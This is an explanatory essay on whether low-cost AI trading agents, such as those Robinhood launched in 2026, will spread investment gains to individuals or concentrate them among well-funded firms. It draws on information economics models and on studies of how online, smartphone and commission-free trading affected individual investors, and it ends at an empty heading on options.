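# Will Cheap AI Agents Spread Economic Returns or Concentrate Them Among Well-Funded Operators?

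## What would it mean for the gains from AI agents to spread or to concentrate?

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that takes actions toward a goal. One agent might read a company's accounts, conclude that its shares look cheap and buy some, while others might write and test software or bargain with a supplier over a price. A chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent. An agent's operator is the person or firm that sets it up, pays for it and keeps what it earns.

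Operators used to need programming skill, or the money to hire programmers, but in share trading that barrier has largely gone. In September 2026 Robinhood, an American broker (a company that carries out customers' trades) with roughly 29 million customers, announced agents inside its phone app. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a user named an agent, picked a model made by OpenAI or Anthropic, and typed instructions in plain English, such as "Buy $200 of Ford stock". Robinhood also plans standing instructions, such as checking the market every morning and trading when certain conditions hold. Large institutions have traded through automated systems for much longer and have recently invested in agents too, according to Semafor's *Robinhood allows users to use AI agents to trade stocks*. Many of them are capitalized firms,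 meaning operators with enough money to buy data, computing, staff and speed.

Individuals and well-funded firms now have the same kind of tool. Evidence on whether this narrows or widens the gap between them is only starting to come in, and the answer also depends on how the gap is defined.

### Returns, and the part of them that takes skill

A return is the gain on an investment as a share of the money put in, and much of it usually has nothing to do with skill. Beta measures how strongly a portfolio moves with the market as a whole. If shares in general earn 10 percentage points more than cash in a year, a portfolio with a beta of 1.2 should beat cash by 12 points, whoever runs it. Alpha is the return above cash that remains after subtracting this market effect and the effect of familiar styles, such as favoring small companies or recent winners. If the portfolio actually beat cash by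 13 points, and style played no part, its alpha is 1 point. An agent that buys volatile technology shares in a good year can therefore earn a high return with no alpha.

An edge is a repeatable reason to expect better returns than one's competitors, such as earlier information, sharper analysis, or cheaper trading.

In a zero-sum market, one participant's gain is another's loss, before costs. Options and futures, which are contracts whose payoff depends on the later price of something else, are zero-sum, as are prediction markets, where people bet on events. Owning shares is different because companies earn profits, so all their shareholders can get richer together. But beating the average is zero-sum even in shares. All investors together hold the market, so the dollars by which some beat it must equal the dollars by which the rest fall behind, even if AI agents make everyone better informed.

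### Equal access is not equal outcomes

Equal access means that anyone can get an agent of a given quality, while equal outcomes means that the people who use one earn similar returns. Brokers' announcements are nearly all about access. In The Daily Upside's *Robinhood's New AI Trader Is Raising Red Flags for Advisors*, Alex Caswell, the founder of the advisory firm Wealth Script Advisor, says that picking stocks takes an edge or a unique approach, and he doubts that any alpha survives when everybody asks the same tool the same broad questions.

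Access to agents does not guarantee that people will use them. In May 2026 Robinhood began letting customers connect their own agents, which took some technical knowledge. By late September customers had opened just over 150,000 accounts for agents, about one for every two hundred customers. In July The Information reported that most customers using agents were experimenting. Some used the agent for research and placed few trades, and others set agents against each other to see which did better. The version inside the app needs no technical knowledge, so these numbers may rise quickly.

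### Where the money can go

If agents produce gains, those gains can go to individual users, well-funded firms, suppliers of models and computing, or customers, who may pay lower prices without running an agent.

A single trade by an individual's agent already involves three of the four. Robinhood charges no commission on shares and earns its money from trading firms, which pay it for customers' orders and aim to profit from the small difference between buying and selling prices. The customer pays for the model by the token, a unit of text a few letters long, although Robinhood is offering the cheapest model free until the end of 2026. A customer whose agent trades all day without making a profit has still brought in revenue for a broker, a trading firm and, unless the model is free, an AI company. That split could change if agents act on news faster than people do, because their orders would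 be harder for trading firms to profit from and the firms may pay brokers less for them. The Information wrote that it was probably too early for anyone involved to judge.

How much of the gains suppliers can keep depends on how much competition they face. Athey and Scott Morton's *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (2025) models an AI supplier with market power that charges businesses both for access to its system and for each use. In the model, usage fees raise the running costs of every business that depends on the system, and access fees keep some businesses from starting. If a regulator caps one fee, the supplier raises the other. The current market for language models looks better than this. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) finds falling prices and real competition from specialized providers in that market, but warns that the structure of AI markets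 as a whole creates significant risks. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of one of its smaller models by 80 percent, to $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written.

The gains don't automatically reach customers or workers either. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) lists the possible results of higher output per worker: better wages, lower prices, shorter hours, more profit, or fewer jobs. It includes competition, ownership, taxes and employees' bargaining power among the factors that decide between these results, but not the quality of the technology.

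### Why the choice of measure matters

Suppose an agent adds 2 percentage points to the yearly return of whoever runs it. It earns an extra $200 on an individual's $10,000 account and an extra $2 million on a $100 million fund. The fund is still 10,000 times as large as the account, but the dollar gap between them has grown by almost $2 million. The agent is therefore neutral if concentration is measured by the ratio of their wealth, but it increases concentration if the measure is the gap in dollars.

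The dollar gap is a poor test on its own because it can widen even when the small investor earns a much higher percentage return. If the account had gained 5 points and the fund 1, the individual would have made $500 and the fund $1 million. Return per dollar, after costs, is a fairer comparison.

Subscription costs can wipe out a small account's gains. Robinhood (2026) prices the add-on data services for its agents at $5 to $30 a month. The most expensive costs $360 a year, which turns the small account's $200 gain into a $160 loss. At a gain of 2 percentage points a year, an account needs $18,000 to cover that subscription. A large fund spends far more on data but spreads the cost over far more money.

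It also matters whose result is reported, because an average can hide the typical user's. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) asked about 1,900 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in exchange for a sum drawn at random between $1 and $500. From their answers, it estimated that the tools were worth a mean of $124.50 a month but a median of about $11, the sum at which half of users would accept. Heavy users pull the average up, and 12 percent of respondents refused even $500. These are stated values, not earnings, but trading profits could easily be as lopsided.

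Looking at how the median individual does after costs and looking at the share of all profit that goes to the best-funded operators can lead to opposite conclusions about whether agents spread gains. Suppose, hypothetically, that agents lift the median individual from 2 points behind the market to level with it, while the largest firms' share of total trading profit rises from 60 to 80 percent. The typical person would have caught up with the market, but profits would be more concentrated.

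### Who expects what

Brokers and AI companies mostly expect agents to spread gains. Vlad Tenev, Robinhood's chief executive, describes them as "tools once reserved for hedge funds, big banks, and quant firms". Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, writes in *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) that individuals and small businesses will gain capabilities that only much larger organizations had before. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is more guarded in *Our principles* (2026), writing that either a few companies or people at large could hold power, and treating the second outcome as something to work for. Robinhood and OpenAI earn more when more people use agents, so their forecasts are weak evidence.

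Some finance researchers, who have less commercial interest in the claim, have found signs of the same thing. Martin (2025), in *AI (ChatGPT) Democratization and Trading Inequality*, describes a study with three coauthors of earnings calls, in which company managers discuss results with investors. Before ChatGPT appeared, the trades of short sellers, who are mostly professionals betting on falling prices, lined up with an AI's reading of the calls, and individuals' trades did not. Afterward, individuals' trades moved toward the AI's reading and short sellers' trades moved away from it. *When AI reads the fine print, markets begin to shift*, from the University at Buffalo School of Management, summarizes a study that found less trading on superior information after ChatGPT's release at the companies where AI could help most. Both studies concern chatbots that help people read, and neither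 shows that individuals earned more. Martin told Koziatek (2025), in *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors*, that the information gap "can go both ways" as institutions build better tools.

The opposing view is that richer operators will run better agents, and more of them. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, point out that agents will differ in capability, tools, budgets, computing power and data, much as human traders do. They expect these differences to matter more among agents than among people, because agents can deal with each other so often that a small advantage has many more chances to produce a gain. They compare this to high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, and cite early negotiation experiments in which the more capable assistant got the better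 deal. A hedge fund study reviewed in *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support. Funds that adopted generative AI earned higher returns, and a disproportionate part of the gain went to the more sophisticated funds.

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most careful account of what the two camps disagree about. It defines agentic inequality as the disparities in power and outcomes that may arise from unequal access to agents and from differences in their quality and number.

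- Availability is whether a person can get and use an agent at all. An agent may be on sale and legal where someone lives and still be out of reach for want of money, digital skill or support for the right language.
- Quality covers the model's intelligence, its speed and reliability, the outside tools and data it can use, and its behavioral tendencies. These can diverge: raw intelligence may become cheap while the best databases stay closed.
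- Quantity is how many agents an operator can run at once. Several modest agents can sometimes beat one strong one, though the benefit shrinks fast when they are all alike.

Sharp and colleagues argue that unequal access to agents differs from earlier divides over computers or the internet for two reasons. An operator with a thousand agents is more like an employer with a large staff than the owner of a better tool, and agents may compete directly against one another. They think agents could deepen existing inequality or reduce it, and guess that access to basic systems will be broad while inequality persists in the most valuable uses. Their paper offers a framework and a research agenda, and they say much of what they describe is still unmeasured. They also caution that the evidence that less experienced workers gain the most from AI comes from people using it as a tool, and may not carry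 over to agents that do the whole job. Robinhood's customers are close to equal with firms on the availability of agents and may use some of the same models, but they are far behind on data and on the number of agents they can afford.

Competition may instead pass most of the gain to customers, leaving little for either group of operators. Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington research group, argues in a blog post excerpted by E-Commerce Times that AI companies will sell a tool to other businesses and must compete for those customers, which limits their profits. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the value of chatbots to American users, beyond what they pay, at $172 billion a year, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* has since raised the figure to $183 billion for July 2026. Consumers worldwide paid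 about $14 billion for such tools in 2025. This comparison somewhat overstates consumers' share of the gains because it leaves out what businesses pay for AI and what they earn with it.

*Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026) supports only part of this argument. In its model of the American economy, adopting AI carries a fixed cost, so large firms adopt first and take market share. As AI gets cheaper, smaller firms adopt it too and win some of that share back. This reversal begins when about 15 percent of firms have adopted AI, and the paper puts current adoption at about 18 percent. But the average markup, the margin of price over cost, rises throughout as AI gets cheaper, because adopters pass only part of their savings on to customers.

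### Investing as a test case

Individual investing is a good place to look for evidence because brokers record every trade and markets price every holding, so researchers can calculate what each person earned. Online brokerage, smartphones and commission-free trading each made individuals' tools cheaper, and there are records of what followed each change. Amateurs also trade in the same market as professionals. Bloomberg's *AI in retail investing set to shake up stock market* (2025) cites a Barclays estimate that individuals directly own about a quarter of American shares.

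Most people who trade individual stocks lose money or do worse than the market, according to Bloomberg's *Robinhood’s AI Agents Won’t Help You Beat the Market* (2026). An agent could help them by finding an edge, which is hard, or by talking them out of expensive habits, which would narrow the gap with the market without requiring an edge.

Investing is a poorer guide to the rest of the economy, because most work is not zero-sum. When an agent handles a plumber's invoices, the plumber saves time and other plumbers lose nothing. That agent only has to be good enough, whereas a trading agent has to be better than the ones it trades against. Some ordinary business does resemble trading, such as bidding for a contract or haggling with a large supplier. If individuals gain nothing from agents in the markets, that will be weak evidence about other work. If they do gain there, competing against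 professionals, it would be surprising if they did not gain elsewhere.

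## What does economic theory predict when good information becomes cheap?

Individuals with AI agents will be trading against firms with better ones, and economists studied a version of that contest long before language models existed. They began by asking why anyone researches investments at all. If share prices already reflected everything there was to find out, research would waste money, since someone who did none could buy at the same correct price. But if nobody did research, prices would drift away from what companies are worth, and the first person to look closely could make a great deal of money.

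Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, described "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". Prices stay just inaccurate enough for traders to recover the cost of the research that limits the inaccuracy.

Their model has a safe asset and a risky one. Anyone who pays a fixed cost learns part of the risky asset's return in advance, and nobody can learn the rest. Traders who don't pay see only the price. They can infer some of what informed traders know, because informed traders buy on good news and push the price up. But they can't infer all of it, because the price also moves for reasons unrelated to news, which economists call noise. In the model, noise comes from random changes in the supply of the risky asset. In a real market, it might come from people selling shares to buy a house.

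The informed traders' advantage shrinks as more traders pay for information, because the market price reveals more of what they know and each of them has fewer uninformed traders to profit from. Traders start or stop buying information until the extra gain from being informed just covers its cost.

Grossman and Stiglitz also worked out how much the uninformed end up missing. They measured uncertainty by the variance of the return, meaning how widely it could scatter around the best forecast. When some traders pay and others don't,

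variance for someone who sees only the price ÷ variance for someone who paid = e^(2ac),

where c is the cost of the information and a is how strongly traders dislike risk. If a times c is 0.1, an uninformed trader faces about 22 percent more variance than an informed one. If the cost then falls by nine tenths, the difference drops to about 2 percent. People who never buy information still end up knowing more when it gets cheaper, because other people's trades put more of it into the price.

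### Who gets paid when entry is cheap

Suppose pricing errors offer $100 million a year in trading gains, which informed traders split equally. If being informed costs each trader $1 million a year, traders keep joining until there are 100 of them, each collecting $1 million and spending $1 million. If AI agents cut that cost to $10,000, there is room for 10,000 traders, but each still only breaks even.

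Traders who net nothing can still earn income, because their costs include a fair wage for their own time and for any staff. The original 100 traders and their analysts may therefore have lived well. Total spending on information is $100 million in both cases, but in the second case much more of it probably goes to companies that sell models and data.

The example so far doesn't account for prices becoming more accurate when 10,000 people hunt for mistakes in them. If this shrinks the pool to $20 million, only 2,000 traders can cover a cost of $10,000 each.

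It also treats all traders as identical. Suppose instead that ten firms each pay $200,000 a year for information worth 100 times as much as an ordinary trader's, and that everyone shares the $20 million in proportion to the value of their information. Ordinary traders now join until there are 1,000 of them, at which point each one's share has fallen to $10,000. Each firm collects $1 million and keeps $800,000 after paying for its information.

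| Ordinary trader's cost | Yearly pool | Ordinary traders | Net profit of each | Net profit of each better-informed firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $100 million | 100 | $0 | no such firms |
| $10,000 | $100 million | 10,000 | $0 | no such firms |
| $10,000 | $20 million | 2,000 | $0 | no such firms |
| $10,000 | $20 million | 1,000 | $0 | $800,000 |
| $5,000 | $20 million | 3,000 | $0 | $300,000 |

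In the last row, ordinary traders' costs halve while the firms' costs stay the same. Cheaper agents make the firms lose a combined $5 million a year, but ordinary traders are no better off because that money pays for the newcomers' tools. A firm keeps a surplus only as long as its information costs less, relative to its value, than that of the last ordinary trader to join.

*Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading* (2026) applies the same logic to software that reads the news. A language model helps a trader only if it cuts the cost of turning text into forecasts by more than competitors' tools do. Its advantage should be largest for complicated articles and for shares that few people trade, where prices take longest to adjust.

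### When agents reach the same conclusions

In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, all informed traders learn the same thing. Once nearly everyone is informed, traders agree on what the asset is worth and have little reason to trade, so the market becomes thin. Agents built on a handful of models could push a market in this direction. Winston Wei Dou and colleagues, in a March 2026 working paper excerpted in National Affairs' *equity prediction markets*, model AI investors that learn by trial and error and compete with humans who have better private information but limited reasoning. The AI investors converge on similar trading rules even when they start from different algorithms. If real agents do the same, people who know something the agents don't may face less competition when they trade on it.

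Agents may also make the same mistakes at the same time. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, warns in a 2026 report that cheaper analysis can create false signals. Trades made on false signals are noise, and Grossman and Stiglitz show that more noise makes information more profitable, so more traders pay for it, until prices are exactly as informative as before. Badly informed agents would therefore add to the noise, and their owners would lose money to better-informed traders.

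### A fixed cost spread over more money

Grossman and Stiglitz assume that all traders are alike and that the amount a trader puts into the risky asset does not depend on wealth. These assumptions make the mathematics manageable but leave out most of what matters for the gap between individuals and firms. Information costs the same to produce whether an investor uses it on $10,000 or $10 billion, so a large investor pays far less for it per dollar invested.

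The large investor's advantage is limited because every strategy has a capacity, the amount of money it can absorb before its own trades remove the profit. A pricing mistake in a tiny company's shares might be worth $5,000 in total. That could interest an individual whose agent costs a few dollars to run, but it is too small for a $10 billion fund unless the fund's own agents can exploit thousands of similar mistakes at almost no cost.

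Kacperczyk, Nosal and Stevens (2015), in *Investor Sophistication and Capital Income Inequality*, built a model in which the advantage of scale grows over time. Investors have a limited capacity to process information (not the same as a strategy's capacity). Wealthier investors start with more of it, following a 1987 argument by Kenneth Arrow. An investor with capacity K who studies an asset cuts the variance of its payoff to e^(−2K) of its original value. Kacperczyk and colleagues then let everyone's capacity grow at the same rate.

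Equal percentage growth in capacity, K, has very unequal effects because the precision of an investor's forecast (one divided by its variance) rises exponentially with K. In the version fitted to American shares, sophisticated investors start with ten times the capacity of the others, and both groups' capacity grows by 9.7 percent a year for 11 years. The ratio stays at ten to one, but the formula implies that a sophisticated investor's forecast goes from about 3 times as precise as an unsophisticated investor's to about 20 times as precise. The sophisticated investors then buy more and bid prices up, and the others, facing lower returns, move to safer assets.

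To compare the model with household data, they set the starting gap in capacity equal to the gap in financial wealth. In 1989 the wealthiest tenth of American households that invested had, on average, 38 times as much financial wealth as the bottom half. By 2013, inequality in capital income (dividends, interest and realized gains) had grown by 134 percent in the model and 109 percent in the data.

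This fit is suggestive, but nobody observed these households' capacity to process information. The paper's figures also show that the gap in return per dollar narrowed, as it does in the model. Sophisticated investors' portfolios beat the others' by 3.0 percentage points a year in 1989–2000 and by 1.3 points in 2001–2012. But sophisticated investors' share of the stock market grew from 23 to 46 percent. That group includes mutual funds, which hold many ordinary people's savings.

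The widening depends on technology multiplying the capacity each investor already had. If agents instead added the same amount of capacity for everyone, the sophisticated investor's forecast would stay about 3 times as precise, however good the agents became. If they added more for unsophisticated investors, the gap in precision would shrink. That seems possible for someone who has never read a company's accounts and now has an agent that can read them. When Kacperczyk and colleagues let investors learn from prices without using any capacity, the gap shrank but did not close.

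### Cheaper access and cheaper information

Technology can also make it easier to invest without making anyone better informed. Mihet (2020), in *Who Benefits from Financial Innovation?*, separates the effects of easier access and better information. In her model, the poorest people stay out of the stock market because taking part has a fixed cost. People with more money invest without special information, and the wealthiest pay to find a skilled fund manager. Only managers do research, since they can spread its cost over many clients.

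In the model, a lower cost of taking part in the stock market reduces inequality, because people with less money enter and gain access to the equity premium, the extra return that shares pay over safe savings. A lower cost of information, however, raises inequality. Managers research more and charge less, so more wealth moves to them and drives prices up. Uninformed investors then earn too little to justify the cost of taking part, and some leave the market. A lower cost of finding a good manager also raises inequality, for much the same reason.

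The result reverses if access gets cheaper faster than information does. Mihet thinks this happened in the United States before the early 2000s, when online brokers cut the cost of trading, and that cheaper information has had the larger effect since. Her later version, *Financial Technology and the Inequality Gap* (2025), concludes that subsidizing information alone can increase inequality. *The Participation Reversal Puzzle* (Mainardi, Mihet and Veldkamp, 2026) attributes 49 percent of the fall in stock market participation after 2007 to technology, and its model also accounts for the rise after the Covid pandemic.

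AI agents lower both costs. Typing an order in plain English makes investing more accessible, and having an agent study a company's accounts makes information cheaper. In Mihet's model, no individual finds it worthwhile to do the research now left to fund managers, but an agent might change that. But access alone may not narrow the gap in returns between sophisticated and unsophisticated investors. *FinTech, investor sophistication and financial portfolio choices* examines Italian households from 2004 to 2020 and finds that this gap generally grew as financial technology improved. It shrank only where everyone could get the technology and had a similar capacity to use it.

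### Cheap analysis of large companies

The same forces may affect businesses that raise money from investors. In *Big Data in Finance and the Growth of Large Firms*, Begenau, Farboodi and Veldkamp (2018) start from the fact that large companies, which also tend to be older, generate more data. As computing improves, investors can forecast these companies' performance more accurately and demand less compensation for risk. Large companies can then raise money more cheaply than small ones and grow faster. In a simulation that starts in 1980, a large company's cost of capital falls from about 50 percent of earnings per share to about 1 percent. A small company lags behind until it builds up a record that investors can analyze.

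In a simulation by Begenau and colleagues, small companies quickly caught up with the large one when given unlimited data histories. Agents that can make sense of a young company's scattered records might have a similar effect. The simulation can't establish how much data mattered historically, because the researchers set the data limits to affect only small companies, for about the first decade. *Big Data and Firm Dynamics* (Farboodi, Mihet and colleagues, 2019) presents a related model that also favors large firms, but small firms that use data well can overtake them if they can finance their early losses, so access to money is again the deciding factor.

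### Gains for people who don't run agents

Some of the gains from cheap information never appear as trading profit. When the pool in the example shrinks from $100 million to $20 million, people who would otherwise have sold too cheaply or paid too much keep $80 million a year, ten times the combined earnings of the ten better-informed firms. Many of these people will never analyze a company or use an agent.

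But Mihet's model suggests that informed money raises share prices on average as well as correcting them, so people who buy later earn a smaller premium. An index fund investor could therefore get both fairer prices and a lower average return.

The outlook is worse for people who pay a skilled manager to invest for them. Jonathan Berk and Richard Green's 2004 model of mutual funds explains why clients of good managers don't beat the market for long. Suppose a manager's return before fees beats the market by 5 percentage points, minus 1 point for every $100 million under management, and the fee is 1 percent. With $100 million in the fund, clients beat the market by 3 points after the fee. Other investors then add money until the fund reaches $400 million, where the manager beats the market by only 1 point and the fee cancels the gain. The manager's fee income has risen from $1 million to $4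 million, and the clients do no better than the market.

If the maker of an agent with a real trading edge sold it to everyone, that edge could shrink in the same way. Subscribers would crowd into the same trades until their extra returns only covered the subscription, and the maker would keep the fees. If rival makers offered equally good agents, competition would push the fees down too.

### What trading records should show

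If these theories are right, cheaper tools should bring in many more participants, and the newest should earn about the market return after costs. They could easily do worse, because traders in these models know their odds and stop buying information that doesn't earn back its cost, while real people may overestimate themselves and keep buying it.

Profits should last for those who own a scarce complement to cheap analysis, something that makes the analysis more valuable and that competitors can't easily buy. Candidates include private data, faster trading, a large amount of capital and good judgment about what to ask an agent to do. Steady alpha for the typical newcomer would count against the theory, as would a fall in the best-funded firms' profits to roughly what they spend on data, staff and computing.

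The models describe what happens once everyone has adjusted. Before then, people who adopt a tool early can earn good returns, until others adopt it too and competition gradually removes the profit. A year of strong results from the first users of AI agents would therefore be consistent with the theory.

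## How did individual investors fare when trading moved online and onto phones?

Individual investors trailed the market even before trading websites and apps existed, largely because they traded so much. *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (Barber and Odean, 2000) examined 66,465 American households with accounts at a large discount broker between 1991 and 1996. The market returned 17.9 percent a year, while the average household earned 16.4 percent and the households that traded most earned 11.4 percent. Over six years at those rates, $10,000 would grow to about $26,900 in the market, $24,900 for the average household and $19,100 for the most active traders. The average household probably did worse than the 1.5-point gap suggests, because it favored small companies and high-beta shares while the market was rising.

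Most of the loss came from trading costs. The average household replaced three quarters of its portfolio each year. Commissions for buying a stock and later selling it came to about 5 percent of the money involved, according to *Is Online Trading Dangerous to Your Wealth?* (Corrigan, 1999), a column for the investing site The Motley Fool. The spread, the gap between buying and selling prices, cost another 1 percent or so.

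Households also chose stocks badly. The stocks they bought generally did worse afterward than the ones they had sold to buy them. If they had picked at random, they would on average have lost only the trading costs.

*Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?* (Barber, Lee, Odean and a coauthor, 2009) used the complete trading history of all investors in Taiwan in the second half of the 1990s. Individuals as a group lost 3.8 percentage points of return a year by trading, a sum equal to 2.2 percent of Taiwan's gross domestic product, while institutions gained 1.5 points a year. Trading costs can't fully explain the individuals' losses, since institutions traded in the same market and came out ahead.

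Nearly all of the individuals' trading losses came from aggressive orders, which are priced to trade immediately against someone else's standing offer. In exchange for that speed, the person placing the order lets the other side choose which prices to offer. According to UC Davis' *Individuals Lose Playing the Market*, half of the institutions' profits went to foreign institutions.

### From the telephone to the web

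*Online Investors* (Barber and Odean, 2002) examines 1,607 American investors who switched from phone to online trading between 1992 and 1995. They beat the market by more than 2 percent a year before the switch and lagged it by more than 3 percent a year afterward. Corrigan gives the details from an early draft of the study.

| | Before going online | After going online |
|---|---|---|
| Share of portfolio replaced each year | 70% | 96% |
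| Cost of buying and later selling a stock | 4.40% | 3.37% |
| Yearly return against the market, before costs | +4.2 points | −1.2 points |
| Yearly return against the market, after costs | +2.4 points | −3.5 points |

The cost of each trade fell by about a quarter, but trading costs rose overall, from 1.8 percentage points of investors' annual returns (4.2 before costs and 2.4 after) to 2.3. That increase explains only half a point of the 5.9-point fall in their returns after costs. The rest came from the stocks they owned, which had been beating the market and no longer did.

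Some of that decline would probably have happened even if the investors had kept trading by telephone. *Does Online Trading Change Investor Behavior?* (2002), a companion version of the study, shows that before the switch they would have done just as well by keeping the portfolio they held at the start of each year. They had held stocks that did well, and people on a lucky run are the most likely to conclude that they are good at trading and sign up for a faster way to do it.

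Barber and Odean used two comparisons to test whether the switchers' returns fell only because a lucky run had ended. They first paired each switcher with a household that had an account of similar size and kept trading by phone. The switchers' performance worsened by 21 to 26 basis points a month more than the phone traders' did, or roughly 2.5 to 3 percentage points a year. This comparison controls for market-wide changes but not for the switchers' earlier luck. So Barber and Odean also paired switchers with phone traders whose returns over the previous 12 months had been most similar, and the results barely changed. If fading luck fully explained the decline, these phone traders' performance should have worsened as much.

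Neither comparison rules out the possibility that people went online because they had already decided to trade more, and would have done so anyway. Barber and Odean acknowledge that the investors who switched may have been successful ones who were especially prone to credit themselves. They still think the online setting contributed, because it gives people a great deal of information and a feeling of control, neither of which necessarily improves their forecasts. In surveys from the period, the average investor expected to earn 15 percent over the next year and expected the market to return 13 percent.

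About 60 percent of the extra trading was speculative, meaning that investors were hoping for a profit rather than, for example, raising cash or rebalancing. Before the switch, the stocks these investors bought did slightly better than the ones they sold, though by too little to rule out chance. Afterward, the stocks they bought did worse than the ones they sold by 31 basis points a month. Median turnover rose only a little, while a tenth of the households raised theirs by 109 percent or more, so the typical switcher changed less than these averages suggest.

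Commissions kept falling in the late 1990s, so these investors may also have been unlucky in their timing. But data from a later, larger group look similar. *All Guts, No Glory* covers 16,831 customers of an internet discount broker from 1999 to 2002. They held few different stocks, took large risks and traded aggressively. Fees made frequent trading harmful, especially for people with small portfolios.

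### Web access in retirement plans

Employees in a company retirement plan are better subjects for testing the effect of easy access than brokerage customers, because most of them haven't chosen to trade. In *How does the Internet affect trading?*, Choi, Laibson and Metrick (2001) studied two large American employers whose 401(k) plans, the standard workplace retirement accounts, began letting participants trade on the web in August 1998. Before that, they had to trade by phone. One plan had over 10,000 participants and the other over 50,000.

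At the smaller plan, the share of participants trading on a given day quadrupled within 18 months. But markets were also getting more volatile, and people were trading more everywhere. To isolate the web's effect, Choi and colleagues controlled for trading at 17 companies whose plans had no web access, as well as for stock returns, volatility and the day of the week. With these controls, the web still raised the frequency of trading by 112 percent at one employer and 81 percent at the other. The amount of money traded rose less, by about half, because web trades were smaller, though this estimate is less certain.

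The participants paid no commission or tax on these trades, so their results reflected their judgment rather than trading costs. Choi and colleagues tested whether money moving into shares predicted the American stock market's performance over the following month. It didn't, and there was weak evidence that participants moved in the wrong direction. Web traders did no worse than phone traders.

The extra trading therefore probably cost each participant little. Its expenses fell on everyone in the plan, including those who never traded.

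### Smartphones

German data come closest to showing that the device itself changes what people buy. *Smart(Phone) Investing?* (Kalda, Loos and colleagues, 2021) uses records from two large banks that launched trading apps in 2010 and 2013. More than 18,000 clients used the apps at least once, and the records show which device they used for each trade.

Kalda and colleagues compared trades that the same person made in the same month on a phone and on other platforms, which holds constant wealth, experience, personality and most passing moods. Comparing app users with other clients would exaggerate the effect of the phone, because app users were younger and more often male, and even before their first phone trade they traded twice as often and bought riskier assets. Comparing the same people before and after they installed the app would be better, but still misleading if they installed it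 because they had developed a taste for risk.

Investors were 5.6 percentage points more likely to buy a lottery-type asset when trading on their phones. These assets have a low price, large price swings and a small chance of a very big gain. They made up about 12 percent of app users' purchases, so this is an increase of nearly half. Phone purchases were also 8.7 points more likely to be of assets in the top tenth of the past year's performers, and 6.6 points more likely to be of assets in the bottom tenth. Investors bought more individual securities and fewer diversified funds on their phones.

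Desktop trades did not become safer once an app arrived, as they should have if investors were only moving their gambles from the computer to the phone. Kalda and colleagues tested this by comparing iPhone and Android owners at one of the banks, which released its app for the two systems at different times. There were some signs that people picked up habits on the phone and took them back to the computer.

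The effects were about two and a half times as large between 5 and 10 p.m. as during market hours, which Kalda and colleagues attribute to tired people deciding by intuition. When they compared trades made at the same hour, the lottery effect fell to 2.1 points. The apps' lists of the day's biggest winners and losers do not seem to be responsible, because leaving those stocks out made almost no difference, and neither does the small screen, because iPad trades looked much the same. More than two years after people started using the app, the effects had not faded. They were stronger among less experienced investors.

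The study measures the quality of purchases by their Sharpe ratio, which is an investment's return above that of a safe asset, divided by its volatility. An investment that returns 6 percentage points a year more than cash, with a volatility of 20 percent, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.3. Over the 12 months after purchase, assets bought by phone had a ratio 0.14 lower than the same investors' other purchases. The average ratio for app users was 0.39. The assets bought by phone were also more volatile, and their returns relative to the market were 0.6 percentage points lower.

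These figures assume that everyone held for the same length of time, so they measure the quality of what people bought better than they measure what people earned. App users also placed only about 15 percent of their trades by phone, so the damage to a whole portfolio was much smaller than the damage per trade, unless the phone habits spread to their other trades.

### Commission-free apps

Robinhood let people trade for free on their phones, and its customers traded heavily. In early 2020 they traded nine times as many shares per dollar in their accounts as customers of E-Trade, an older online broker. About half of Robinhood's customers had never invested before. Two groups of researchers used the same public data, a count of how many Robinhood users owned each stock from 2018 to 2020, but formed very different impressions of how well those users did.

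In *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns*, Barber, Huang and colleagues (2021) picked out the roughly ten stocks each day whose number of Robinhood owners had grown by the largest percentage, which gave them almost 5,000 episodes. Over the next 20 trading days, these stocks lost an average of 4.7 percent relative to what one would expect from the market. Losses were larger after more extreme jumps, reaching 19.6 percent over the following month in the 45 cases where the number of owners had grown by at least 750 percent in a day.

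The app steered some of this buying. Robinhood listed the 20 stocks with the day's largest price moves, up or down, among companies worth more than $300 million. Barber and colleagues compared companies just above that cutoff with companies just below it whose prices had moved as much, and found that Robinhood users were more likely to buy the ones on the list. Short sellers seem to have noticed the crowds, because they bet against these stocks much more than usual.

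Welch (2022), in *The Wisdom of the Robinhood Crowd*, instead measured how users' holdings performed as a whole. He built a portfolio that weighted each stock by how many users owned it. From mid-2018 to mid-2020 this portfolio had positive alpha. Its timing was also good, since Robinhood users bought more shares when the market crashed in March 2020 and held them through the recovery.

Both findings can be true because one covers the stocks people rushed into and the other covers the stocks they owned. On one afternoon in August 2020, 645,535 Robinhood users held Apple. A tiny company that goes from 1,000 owners to 2,000 in a day easily counts as a case of herding, but its weight in Welch's portfolio is still about 0.3% of Apple's. Most of the popular holdings were big companies, and Barber and colleagues found losses after herding only at companies worth less than $1 billion.

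The two studies differ on how well Robinhood's users performed as a group. Barber and colleagues calculate that the users' overall performance was not reliably different from the market's after adjusting for risk, and two years is a short time to establish alpha. Either way, the users as a group don't appear to have fallen behind.

Neither study shows what a typical user earned. The data include how many users owned each stock but not how much each one owned, so, as UCLA Anderson Review points out, someone could have owned one share of a stock that soared and a thousand of a stock that collapsed. A beginner who bought and held Apple probably did well, while someone who bought each day's most exciting small company probably lost a lot.

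### Options

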